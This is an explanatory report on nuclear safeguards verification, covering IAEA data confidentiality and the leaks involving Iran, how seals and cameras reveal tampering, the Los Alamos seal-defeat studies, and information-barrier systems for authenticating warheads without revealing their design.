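Even a camera that records only what the parties agreed to produces recordings that someone has to store. An inspectorate gradually builds up a detailed picture of the host's facilities, which the host wants to keep from its enemies. The inspectorate also has to keep its own secrets from the host, such as what it suspects and what it plans to ask. The IAEA has found that Iran obtained some of the agency's confidential papers, and it admits that someone stole data from one of its servers in or before 2012. Iran's accusation that the agency passed information to Israel is much less well established.

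### What the agency holds

In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements with the IAEA. They send the agency accounts of their nuclear material and questionnaires that describe the design of any nuclear facilities. The agency adds its inspectors' measurements, laboratory results, data from remote equipment, satellite images and information about trade. Iran alone received 493 inspections and 144 checks of design information in 2024, according to figures quoted in the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

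The agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from 1972, obliges it to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, except that it may give its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, whatever specific information the Board needs. The agency may collect only the minimum information necessary, and a state can insist that inspectors read especially sensitive designs on the state's premises so that the designs are not sent to Vienna.

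In 1997 the agency introduced the additional protocol, under which states give it considerably more information. The protocol requires rules for protecting that information, including procedures for handling breaches and alleged breaches, and the Board approved such rules the same year. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says that under these rules staff classify information and see only what their work requires. They keep the more highly classified material on systems with no connection to the internet.

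The IAEA relies on its members for some of this protection. In its *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a list of projects needing outside support, the safeguards department asked governments for money, consultants and experts on loan to help it assess threats and detect intrusions. Its security staff had noticed attackers becoming more capable. The request went to governments with support programmes at the agency, a group that by 2025 included China, Russia and the United States. The agency probably has no better option on its budget, but UNSCOM also borrowed experts from governments with their own interest in the information it collected.

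### Iran reads the inspectors' papers

In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained secret IAEA documents years earlier. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran used confidential IAEA documents to mislead agency* (2022), the documents circulated among senior officials in Iran's nuclear programme from 2004. OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* says the officials could use them to prepare cover stories and falsify records. The Journal relied on Middle Eastern intelligence officials, who may have had reasons to want the story published, but it had also seen documents, including Iranian records in Persian.

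Three years later the agency itself made a similar finding. Its 31 May 2025 report to the Board described conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired highly confidential agency documents. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that these included questions inspectors planned to ask. The agency warned that this "may undermine the effective application of safeguards in Iran". Within days, Iran's mission replied that the passage was slander, unsupported by any proof, and demanded that the agency withdraw it.

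The agency did not publish its evidence, but the finding is probably right. The agency can recognize its own documents, and it had little to gain from announcing that it had failed to protect them. As Albright and colleagues point out, the report did not explain how Iran got the documents. Few people outside the agency would probably see a list of questions for a coming inspection, so the source may have been an employee or the agency's own network, but that is a guess.

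A host's answers are much weaker evidence of honesty if it has read the inspectors' questions in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest state has a 95% chance of answering consistently, and a cheating state that hears the questions for the first time has a 20% chance. Consistent answers then multiply the odds that the state is honest by almost five. If preparation raises the cheating state's chance to 90%, the same answers hardly change the odds. An inspector who does not know about the leak will still treat the answers as good evidence.

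Environmental swabs are harder to prepare for than questions. Albright and colleagues describe Varamin, a secret pilot plant for converting uranium, which Iran cleaned up in 2004. Inspectors who gained access sixteen years later still found man-made uranium particles, which Iran attributes to sabotage. But cleaning sometimes works. By June 2004, Iran had cleared Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of its weapons programme, so thoroughly that inspectors could not take environmental samples. A leaked list of sites to visit could therefore do even more damage than a leaked list of questions.

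The agency also gives some of this warning officially, because it has to ask for access. After it asked in 2019 to visit Marivan, a site for testing explosives, someone demolished buildings in the site's support area. Albright and colleagues blame Iran, while Iran's mission blames people scavenging for scrap iron.

### The server that nobody had wiped

On 25 November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. Two days later the agency acknowledged that someone had hacked one of its servers (AP, *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked*, 2012). Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said the information came from an old server the agency had shut down some time before (DW, *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012).

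The theft is therefore well established, but its date and method are uncertain. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) says the group had "somehow acquired" the server, which nobody had wiped. If the server was already off, either the hackers had copied the data earlier or someone had obtained the hardware.

Parastoo soon claimed to have taken more from one of the agency's newer servers, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. That theft would have been more serious, but the claim came from the hackers themselves. The agency did not say who might be behind the group, and its Farsi name is weak evidence that Iran was involved.

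The group wanted the experts whose contact details it had published to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. RFE/RL reported that the group also threatened to publish more personal information if the killing of Iranians linked to their country's nuclear programme continued. This made the leak a threat to the experts' safety. The agency promised to take "all possible steps" to protect its systems, but it could easily have wiped the old server earlier.

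### Could inspection data help someone choose targets?

On 14 May 2025 two IAEA inspectors left Iran's Fordow enrichment plant with several pages of its design questionnaire and took them to Vienna. They should have returned the pages to the agency's workroom at the plant. The agency gave them back on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. Less than three weeks later Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined in, and the attacks damaged Fordow.

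The IAEA disclosed the incident that September in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By its account, the pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. In August Iran had called the inspectors' actions a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrawn their designation, meaning its consent for them to inspect there. The agency considered this unjustified because nobody had breached confidentiality.

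The few pages of the questionnaire probably added little to what the attackers knew about Fordow. Western intelligence had discovered the site before its public exposure in 2009, so the attackers had had more than fifteen years to study it. Iran still has a point about how the pages were handled. The agency may well be right that no outsider saw them, but it would be hard to prove that nobody copied them in those twelve days.

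Iran has also accused the agency of passing information to Israel. This remains an accusation, and it is separate from two other Iranian complaints. In October 2025 Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said that Grossi's earlier public remarks had paved the way for the attacks (Press TV (2025)). Iran's mission had complained in June that the agency relied on documents from Israel. Israel said in 2018 that it had stolen 55,000 pages and 55,000 digital files on Iran's nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran, as Iran International recounts, and Albright and colleagues write that the IAEA has the entire archive. Iran can reasonably dislike the agency's use of Israeli documents, but this does not show that the agency gave Israel anything in return.

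Iran Daily printed a stronger argument in December 2025, one that doesn't depend on anyone breaking the rules. It argued that if inspectors visited Iranian sites in wartime, they would report to the Board, the Board's members would inform their governments, and the information would reach Iran's enemy. The standard agreement permits inspectors' findings to be reported to the Board. The United States, which bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, has a seat on the Board.

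In November 2025 the Board told Grossi to include the locations, quantities and chemical forms of Iran's uranium in his reports, which is the sort of information that Iran worries about. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) mentions regular vehicle traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Board received this report on 4 June 2026 and made it public six days later. Any government could have bought the satellite images of this traffic, but they would have meant less to one that did not know what was in the tunnels.

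The IAEA Board has good reason to ask how much uranium Iran has and where it is, since it can't otherwise judge whether Iran has diverted any. Iran's argument would also allow any state under threat to refuse inspection for as long as the threat lasted. But press reports that UNSCOM's information helped the United States choose targets in 1998 give some basis to Iran's fear that its information could be used the same way. Stricter classification in Vienna would not remove that fear, because the Board is entitled to the information.

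### What the accusations changed

The effect of these accusations on cooperation is hard to isolate because Board votes and air strikes came at about the same time. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the attacks began the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA 2025). The next day the Board adopted a request for more detailed reports, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

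In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month. In early June inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but they still had no access to Iran's other declared facilities.

This timing suggests that the votes and the attacks mattered much more than any leak. The agency lost two experienced inspectors over the incident at Fordow. Iran's mission would probably consider that minor, since in its June 2025 reply it defended earlier removals by pointing out that 125 inspectors worked in the agency's Iran office. But the fear that inspection data will reach an attacker gives Iran a reason to refuse access, and the agency can't easily answer it, even by showing that its own staff have leaked nothing.

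### Which data could an inspectorate do without?

The inspectorate can most easily give up data it no longer uses, like the contact details on the old server. It could also give up detailed floor plans, since inspectors mostly need them during a visit. The 1972 agreement already allows these plans to stay with the host. A signed page count at the exit might have prevented the mistake at Fordow.

Leaving everything with the host would be a mistake, though. The agency used Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and past operating records to estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began in June 2025. If all this information had been kept in a locked room in Iran, the agency would have lost it along with its access, much as it lost the recordings from Karaj.

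Old records can also become useful later. In its May 2025 report, the agency connected four sites and some missing uranium to a single undeclared programme that ended in the early 2000s. Iran maintains that the Board closed these questions in 2015. If the agency had deleted its files then, it would have had much less to compare with the particles it found in 2019 and 2020.

An inspectorate will always have suspicions and plans of its own to protect, but it can shorten the time in which someone could steal them. Inspectors could choose some sites at random on the morning of a visit, or write their final questions after they arrive. For digital records, the inspectorate could keep only a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals any later change, while the host keeps the data. This would greatly reduce what could leak, but inspectors would have very little to examine if the host stopped cooperating.

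## How do seals and cameras show that someone has tampered?

The IAEA relies on seals and cameras to show that someone has interfered with drums of uranium, casks of spent fuel, valves, doors or the agency's own instruments. A hash can show that someone has changed a file, but most of what the IAEA watches is physical. In 2023, by its own count, the agency verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission.

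### What an inspector learns from a seal

A seal needs a unique identity, so that nobody can swap it unnoticed for another of the same kind, and a closure that nobody can open and shut again without leaving a trace. A passive seal raises no alarm, so the agency finds out that one was broken only when an inspector returns to examine it.

The IAEA has used the same type of metal seal since the 1960s. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. The inspector runs a wire around the item and through the seal, then snaps a copper cap onto the base. Unique markings inside the cap and base identify the seal. On a return visit, possibly years later, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal back to Vienna for examination.

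A laboratory in Vienna is out of the host's reach and can examine a seal more carefully than an inspector can in a storage hall. But by the time the laboratory finds a problem, the inspector has left the site. The method also requires transporting many seals. In 2009 the IAEA removed and verified 19,662 seals and checked only 8,532 in place, according to figures in its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

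A newer passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, lets inspectors check for tampering on site. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching the seal, which go to headquarters. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with a special reader and compares the pictures. If something is wrong, the inspector can question the operator during the same visit. But the agency then has to keep the reader, as well as its other equipment, out of the host's hands.

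Inspectors can also check passive fibre-optic seals on site. The loop is a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so light shone through the rest makes a pattern that is very hard to reproduce. Inspectors photograph the pattern when the seal is closed and compare the seal with that photograph on each visit, without removing it.

Electronic seals, the active type, often monitor the loop by sending light through a fibre. Unlike passive seals, they record when each opening happened, so the agency can match it with an operation that the host declared. Inspectors can read the log on site, or the agency can collect it over a data link. But the inspector has to trust a clock, a battery, software and usually a secret key, as well as the physical seal.

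Any type of seal shows only whether someone opened the closure it is attached to. It does not identify what is in the container or show whether someone went in through the wall, so inspectors also have to examine the container. The IAEA reports that in 2024 inspectors used a laser mapping system to do this on casks of spent fuel in Canada.

### One picture, from the lens to the reviewer

Suppose an agency camera hangs over a pond of spent fuel and takes a picture every few minutes. Months later, the agency wants to use one of those pictures as evidence that nobody moved any fuel.

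If the host stages the scene before the camera takes a picture, every later step will preserve a misleading image, and better cryptography can't fix this. Inspectors have to check the scene in other ways, for instance by measuring some of the fuel themselves.

The camera must then compute a hash of the image, the time and a serial number, and sign that hash with a private key stored inside the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone later alters a pixel or the time, and a deleted picture leaves a gap in the serial numbers. The signature does not protect against someone who has extracted the key, or against changes made between the image sensor and the signing circuit. Designers therefore want the sensor, the key and the signing circuit close together inside one protected housing.

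Encryption protects confidentiality rather than revealing tampering. The IAEA explains that safeguards data travel over unsecured paths, both between parts of a system and to headquarters, and that it may encrypt them to assure states that the data stay confidential. This keeps outsiders from seeing pictures of the pond, but hides nothing from the agency, which has to decrypt the pictures to use them.

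The picture may then stay in storage at the facility for weeks or months. The agency seals its cameras and keeps the computers that collect data from its unattended radiation, temperature and pressure detectors in tamper-indicating cabinets. Long-lasting batteries keep the cameras recording if the power fails. A good housing should show that someone opened it, but it can't bring back a recording that someone has taken or destroyed, like the one missing from Karaj.

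Remote transmission sends a copy of the data off-site before anyone can tamper with the original, and it saves inspectors from collecting the data by hand. Where possible, the agency now draws data directly from cameras and sensors, which leaves fewer machines in between for someone to interfere with. But the host can cut the link, and the resulting gap in the data may look much the same as one caused by a storm.

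A connection can also make the host more suspicious. The cameras at Karaj had no connection, which made Iran's hacking claim easier to rebut but left Iran with the only recordings. An inspectorate has to choose between these problems, and having no copy of the recordings is probably worse if the host might suddenly end cooperation.

Finally, inspectors have to compare the pictures with what the operator declared, which takes a lot of time with well over a thousand cameras running. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized deep-learning software to help review images at seven facilities in Canada and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that this saves substantial time. But if the software fails to flag an important picture, an inspector may never look at it.

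National and regional authorities supply some of the cameras that they and the agency use jointly. This saves money, but the agency then has to authenticate hardware from an authority that has its own role in the system.

The agency also reports that its digital surveillance, radiation-measuring and unattended monitoring systems and its electronic seals exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. That is impressive for equipment left alone in nuclear plants for long periods. However, the agency calculates the figure from system failures, so it would not reflect undetected tampering.

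### The seals that Los Alamos defeated

In the 1990s a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied how hard it was to get past a seal unnoticed. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reports that the team defeated all 94 designs it examined, using cheap, low-technology methods. Some of the designs were commercial and others were developed by the US government, and most were in widespread use.

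Defeating a seal took 4.3 minutes and cost $56 on average. More expensive seals were hardly any better. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.08, and each extra dollar added less than one second on average.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed 198 more seals with the same outcome, and high-technology seals were again no harder to defeat than many simple ones. By 2005 the team had studied hundreds of seals. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) reported that these included at least 20 in nuclear use somewhere in the world, and that the team could defeat every one quickly.

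These results suggest that an intact seal doesn't prove that nobody has tampered, but they don't show that a host could open IAEA seals at will.

The testers knew each design, and the times are for a well-practised person who had already learned to defeat the seal. They exclude the weeks that someone might spend learning. This omission matters less when the adversary is a state rather than a burglar, because a state can spend weeks learning and can watch inspectors attach the agency's seals for years.

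The sample also differed from what the agency uses. Of the first 94 designs, 28 were adhesive tapes and only three were electronic. The 20 nuclear seals may have included some that states use to guard their own material. Johnston and Garcia counted a seal as defeated if the inspection procedure for that seal would have missed the entry, so each result depends on the procedure as well as the seal. A laboratory examination in Vienna is presumably harder to pass than a quick visual check of a seal on a lorry door.

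A host would also have to succeed repeatedly. If it wants to empty 20 sealed containers and has a 90% chance of getting past each seal unnoticed, its chance of getting past all 20 is about 12% (0.9^20), assuming the attempts are independent. They may not be, because a trick that the inspectors' procedure can't detect could work on every seal.

The team thought that small, cheap changes to most seals, or to how people used them, would make the seals much better. They thought it would also help to tell inspectors what an attack was likely to look like. In 2002 Johnston and his co-authors complained that users almost never made such changes.

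By 2005 Johnston and colleagues had a more basic objection to conventional seals, which must preserve evidence of opening even though the person who opened the seal wants to remove it. They proposed storing a secret in the seal at the start and having the seal erase it on opening. An intruder then has no evidence to remove and would instead have to recreate the erased secret. Their working prototype contained less than $8 worth of parts.

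Their design also displays a number that the inspector has to report, so headquarters can tell that the inspector checked the seal. Alarms can work on the same principle. A device can regularly send an "all OK" message that only the inspectorate can recognize, so that blocking the signal raises the alarm. Johnston's team was promoting its own invention, and the seal still has to detect the opening before it can erase anything. But the idea seems sound, and it would suit tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips as well as drums of uranium.

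Treaty inspectors may also be forbidden to touch a container, and may have to watch while the host's staff attach or remove the seal. The prototype was partly meant to solve this problem. Johnston and colleagues wrote that few seals, if any, were designed for an installer who might be the adversary.

### What has changed since

The IAEA is replacing the metal seal that was in use when Los Alamos did this work. It piloted the new passive seal in 2022 and planned to expand its use from 2023. In 2025 it described the new seal as still "gradually" replacing the old one. This is slow, but the agency has thousands of seals in place and has to authorize equipment before using it routinely.

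The agency has also begun to replace its main electronic seal, which dates from the agency's move to fibre-optic loops. The replacement, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, and engineers had finished designing a wireless version. "Asymmetric" probably refers to public-key cryptography, in which a person can check a signature without holding the secret needed to make one. That would be useful where two inspectorates share a seal, since both could verify its reports without being able to forge them.

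Elsewhere the agency is using fewer individual seals. A laser curtain detects anyone who enters a defined storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask inside. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed these curtains at five facilities in four states.

It is hard to tell how much more secure the new seals are. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the agency tested prototypes of the passive seal in field conditions and extreme situations. The article does not mention skilled people trying to defeat it, the test Los Alamos applied. The agency may well have arranged such tests and, with good reason, kept the results private.

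*Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists work for which the IAEA still needs outside support, including better containment technology and the ability to assess the vulnerabilities of unattended systems and detect breaches rapidly. Neither is among the 17 items that the IAEA marks as top priorities, although new capabilities for cameras are.

Another of those top priorities is tracking transport casks without an inspector present. Older Los Alamos work by Johnston and colleagues is still a useful warning. They pointed out that civilian satellite navigation signals are not authenticated, and that people tend to start treating devices made for counting stock as if they provided security.

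### Why the agency uses several layers

The IAEA's basic method is accountancy. Inspectors count items, measure some of them and compare the results with the state's records. Seals and cameras back this up between measurements.

Where measuring again would be very difficult, the agency may use two devices that work in different ways. A typical pair is a seal on a cask and a camera pointed at it. If a host had a 30% chance of defeating the seal and an independent 20% chance of defeating the camera, it would have a 6% chance of defeating both. In the year to June 2025, the agency approved a dual system of this kind for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

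That calculation assumes the two devices are independent, and they may not be. One dishonest inspector could compromise both, and so could one stolen set of keys if the devices shared it. Two cameras of the same model would add much less protection than a camera and a seal. Cameras and seals can also protect each other, since a camera can watch the seals while a seal on the camera's housing can show whether someone has opened it.

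Erickson, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, says that no single tool shows inspectors everything, and that their confidence comes from combining surveillance, sampling and accounting. Unlike the other two, sampling can point to undeclared material, as it did at Varamin.

The layers have worked in Ukraine, where fighting has limited inspectors' access to some facilities. The agency credits remote data collection, unattended monitors, seals and cameras with helping to maintain continuity of knowledge. Ukraine's power companies also resumed moving spent fuel to a central store at Chornobyl, where the agency relies on unattended monitoring and remote transmission. But the Ukrainian government wants this equipment to keep running, so the example doesn't show how well the layers would work against a government that wanted to tamper with them.

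### When the record breaks

If one seal fails and the host cooperates, inspectors can usually recover by checking the camera's pictures for the same period and measuring the material again. Spent fuel is harder to measure because it is intensely radioactive and may be inside a closed container. In January 2026 the agency was still seeking help to measure the contents of closed containers in storage ponds. Fuel in a geological repository would be harder still to measure, because nobody intends to bring it back up. The agency and several governments are using computer simulations to study whether muons, which are produced by cosmic rays and can pass through rock, could reveal what is inside a repository.

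A state can defeat every layer of monitoring at once by ending access altogether. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, and Erickson notes that outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne traces of nuclear activity and seismic data. These can reveal a nuclear test or a new building, but they can't account for a particular drum of uranium.

In Iran the agency has lost track of highly enriched uranium that it had previously measured. The Daily Herald reports that, under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By June 2026 they had not done so for nearly a year. In January the IAEA (2026) had told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it would not be able to conclude that nobody had diverted the material. The agency no longer has the evidence to say whether Iran diverted any of it.

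If inspectors return, they will have to rebuild their account of Iran's uranium from the beginning. They would ask Iran to declare how much is left and where it is, then measure it and compare the total with the agency's estimate of what Iran had when the attacks began. A close match would settle most of the doubt, but a shortfall would be much harder to interpret, because some of the uranium could be under rubble or dispersed by the bombing.

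## How can an instrument check a warhead without revealing its design?

Seals and cameras can show that nobody has swapped a container's contents since inspectors last measured them, but the first measurement is difficult when the contents are a nuclear warhead. A state that has agreed to dismantle its warheads could dismantle convincing fakes and hide the real ones, so inspectors want evidence that each object is a real warhead. The obvious way is to measure the object's radiation, but that would also reveal a good deal about the warhead's design.

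### What the radiation gives away

Every nuclear warhead contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both. Each isotope, or variety, of these elements emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy produces a spectrum, and the peaks in it show which isotopes the object contains.

This method identifies warheads very well. Fuller, in *Verification on the Road to Zero*, describes an American campaign at the Pantex plant in which teams measured more than 30 complete warheads and nuclear components. They could clearly tell apart all five warhead types they examined, and could distinguish seven types of pit (the core of a warhead's first stage), except for two very similar ones.

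The same spectrum gives away much more than the type. Bukharin, in *Russian and US technology development*, quotes American laboratory experts on what an analyst could work out from it:

- the relative heights of the peaks show the plutonium's isotopic composition, which Russian law classifies;
- the strength of the peaks, combined with the detector's efficiency and position, sets a lower limit on the mass;
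- the products of radioactive decay show roughly how long ago someone prepared the material;
- the background between the peaks helps to estimate the thickness of whatever surrounds it.

A rival could use details of a warhead's design to improve its countermeasures, as *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) points out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others to make nuclear weapons, so even a government willing to show its warheads' spectra to IAEA inspectors, who come from many countries, would have a legal reason not to.

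### Measuring accurately, then hiding the result

An information barrier encloses the detector and its computer so that only a yes or no reaches the display outside. The idea predates the term and was applied in the early 1980s, when the IAEA needed to check that centrifuge plants were making only low-enriched uranium, without learning the operators' commercial secrets. *Information Barriers* (Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, 2001) describes an instrument that inspectors could use on pipes outside the centrifuge hall. It displayed either "low-enriched uranium confirmed" or "not confirmed", and its memory was empty by the end of the session.

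Close and colleagues prefer to measure warhead material as accurately as possible and then protect the data. They advise against using a cruder detector, which would collect fewer secrets but be more likely to give the wrong verdict.

*Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2000) recommends several moderately strong layers of protection instead of a single very strong one, so that no single failure releases a secret. In the American designs, metal cabinets block radio signals, and data can travel to the display but not back. The computers keep measurements only in memory that empties when the power goes off, and a circuit called a security watchdog cuts the power if anyone opens a door.

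These measures protect the host, but *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) observes that information barriers shift the inspector's challenge from checking the warhead to checking the barrier itself.

### Attributes and templates

In the attribute method, the computer inside the barrier checks whether the object meets agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In the template method, the computer checks whether the object's radiation matches a recording from a reference object that inspectors already believe to be a genuine warhead or component.

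According to Bukharin, templates were the leading candidate until 1999, when American and Russian work shifted to attributes. He thinks the shift happened partly because the two countries urgently needed a way to check plutonium bound for a new store at Mayak, in Russia. American experts also disagreed about how to obtain the first template and how to keep it safe between inspections. The attribute method avoids both problems because it needs no reference object.

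The weakness of checking attributes is that anything that meets the thresholds will pass. Weapons-grade plutonium of the right mass would satisfy tests of composition and mass even if it had never been in a warhead. Adding more attributes makes a fake harder to produce, but each one has to be a true fact about warheads. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique* (2017) notes that the attributes may therefore be sensitive themselves. Attributes also work poorly for uranium, whose most useful gamma rays are weak. Bukharin writes that, as of 2001, nobody had a usable attribute for highly enriched uranium that a detector could measure from the object's own radiation.

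A template is much harder to match by accident, but the method works only if the reference object is a real warhead. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, identical fakes will pass and real warheads will fail. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes. This is a good argument, but Fuller points out that it doesn't help with warhead types the host has already taken out of service.

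The two sides also have to prevent anyone from altering the stored template. If small manufacturing differences cause a genuine warhead to fail the check, the host may know why but be unable to explain without revealing classified data.

Fuller concludes that telling one type of warhead from another will almost certainly require templates. Bukharin expected attributes to be more practical in the short term, particularly for plutonium already removed from warheads, which the United States and Russia were then trying to put under inspection.

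### A weapon component at Los Alamos

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could monitor weapons material that the two countries no longer needed. Mayhew writes in *Verification Is Possible* that Russia proposed it. The participants drafted a model agreement under which a state could not normally take back material it had submitted. They also chose three things for the instrument to check: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount.

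American experts showed a first prototype at a Trilateral Initiative workshop in Los Alamos in June 1999. They demonstrated a second to a Russian delegation on 16 August 2000, this time using a pit from a US nuclear weapon. The second demonstration was formally separate from the initiative but involved many of the same people.

Avens, Doyle and Mullen, in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, list six attributes:

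| Attribute | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks clearly above background |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than 0.1 of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 g of plutonium |
| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 |
| Oxide | None detected |
| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors more than 15% from the average of all eight |

The United States had already publicly disclosed that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 g, so a green light for mass revealed nothing new about the design. The team dropped a seventh attribute, the presence of gallium, because it found no feasible way to measure gallium.

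Everyone changed clothes and shoes before entering the hall. The Americans first measured two unclassified samples, an asymmetric stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide, in open mode to check that the system worked correctly. They then switched to secure mode, in which only the lights worked, and measured the pit, which had the declared weapons-grade characteristics. The Russians chose the oxide over the plates for a second measurement in secure mode. Finally, the Americans showed that the watchdog shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

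Avens and colleagues write that the system "performed perfectly". They also disclose that one of its two tests for oxide relied on a gamma-ray peak they had attributed to oxygen and later traced to nitrogen. The system could give the right answers on one occasion despite a faulty test, and an inspector who sees only lights is unlikely to notice such an error.

Kütt (2015), in *Arms-Control Lessons from the Volkswagen Scandal*, writes that a Russian scientist at a demonstration of an American information barrier reportedly joked that all he saw was a green LED connected to a battery. Kütt dates the joke to the early 2000s but doesn't name the event. It may have been the August demonstration, but the Americans also presented the concept at a workshop that November.

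If the joke was about August 2000, it was a little unfair. The delegation had chosen a sample for the Americans to measure again, and the system had shown red for oxide, which a green LED on a battery could not do. But the Russians could not check the pit themselves, and a system rigged to pass it could still have given correct results for the other samples.

### The Russian system at Sarov

Russia's weapons institute at Sarov built the next system, called AVNG, with American funding. The two sides signed the contract in November 2001 and demonstrated the finished system in June 2009.

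AVNG occupied a shielded room rather than the shielded cabinets used in the American prototypes. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, describes a gamma-ray detector, a neutron detector and computers inside the room, and a panel of red and green lights outside it. Staff put a sealed container into the neutron detector and close the door before the measurement begins.

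The system checks the three Trilateral attributes. It looks for plutonium's characteristic gamma-ray peaks, then compares the peaks of plutonium-240 and plutonium-239 to check whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. To estimate the mass, the detector counts neutrons that arrive together, because plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once. The computer uses this count to estimate the amount of plutonium-240, then uses the isotopic ratio to calculate the total mass of plutonium, which has to be more than 2 kg.

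In secure mode, the operator sees only the lights. In open mode, a monitor and printer also give the full measurements, so inspectors can check the system against plutonium of known mass and composition. The system allows open mode only if the container has grooves cut into its sides that mark the contents as unclassified. It has no permanent memory for measurements, and it wipes its temporary memory after each use or if anything unexpected happens.

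### An invented container

Suppose a container holds 4 kg of plutonium, 6% of it plutonium-240 and the rest plutonium-239.

1. The gamma-ray detector finds plutonium's peaks, so the first light turns green.
2. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 6/94, or about 0.064. This is below 0.1, so the second light turns green.
3. The neutron detector finds the equivalent of 240 g of plutonium-240. The computer divides this by 6% to get 4 kg, which is above 2 kg, so the third light turns green.

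Now suppose the detector finds the same 240 g of plutonium-240, but in plutonium with a ratio of 0.25. That isotope makes up a fifth of this material, so the total mass is only 1.2 kg. The first light is green and the other two are red. The neutron signal from the plutonium-240 is much the same in both cases, so the computer needs the gamma-ray measurement to work out the total mass.

In the first case, the inspector learns that the container holds more than 2 kg but not that it holds 4 kg. The mass stays secret only if the threshold is fixed. An inspector who could change the threshold before each measurement could halve the range of possible masses with each one. If the detector were accurate enough, ten measurements would narrow a range of 8 kg to about 8 g. The Los Alamos system kept its thresholds in read-only memory.

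Three green lights would not show that the plutonium came from a warhead, since an ingot of the same material would pass too. This was probably acceptable for the Trilateral Initiative, because a state that submitted such an ingot would still be giving up plutonium it could have used in a weapon. But it would be a serious gap if the goal were to verify that a particular warhead had been dismantled.

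### What the Sarov demonstration tested

The American observers sat in a conference room in an open area, connected by telephone to the secure area where the Russians ran AVNG. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that for three days the Russians took measurements in the morning and the observers watched videos of them in the afternoon. To check that the videos were genuine, the observers gave the Russians objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera.

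The system showed the correct lights for 1 kg and 3.5 kg of plutonium with a ratio of 0.07, and for 1 kg with a ratio of 0.25. It also gave the correct result for an "imitator", which emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the Russians opened a door in secure mode or cut the power, the system shut down as designed.

The Russians then filled in the grooves on the container with the 0.25 ratio, so that the system would treat its contents as secret. This was a clever test because the observers already knew what the lights should show. But it was the only plutonium measurement in secure mode that Kondratov and colleagues list, and it should have produced one green light and two red ones. The observers therefore never saw three green lights in secure mode, the result an inspector would most often have to rely on. The list also omits a fourth source that the Russians had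 made, whose 2 kg of plutonium and ratio of 0.10 were right at the two thresholds.

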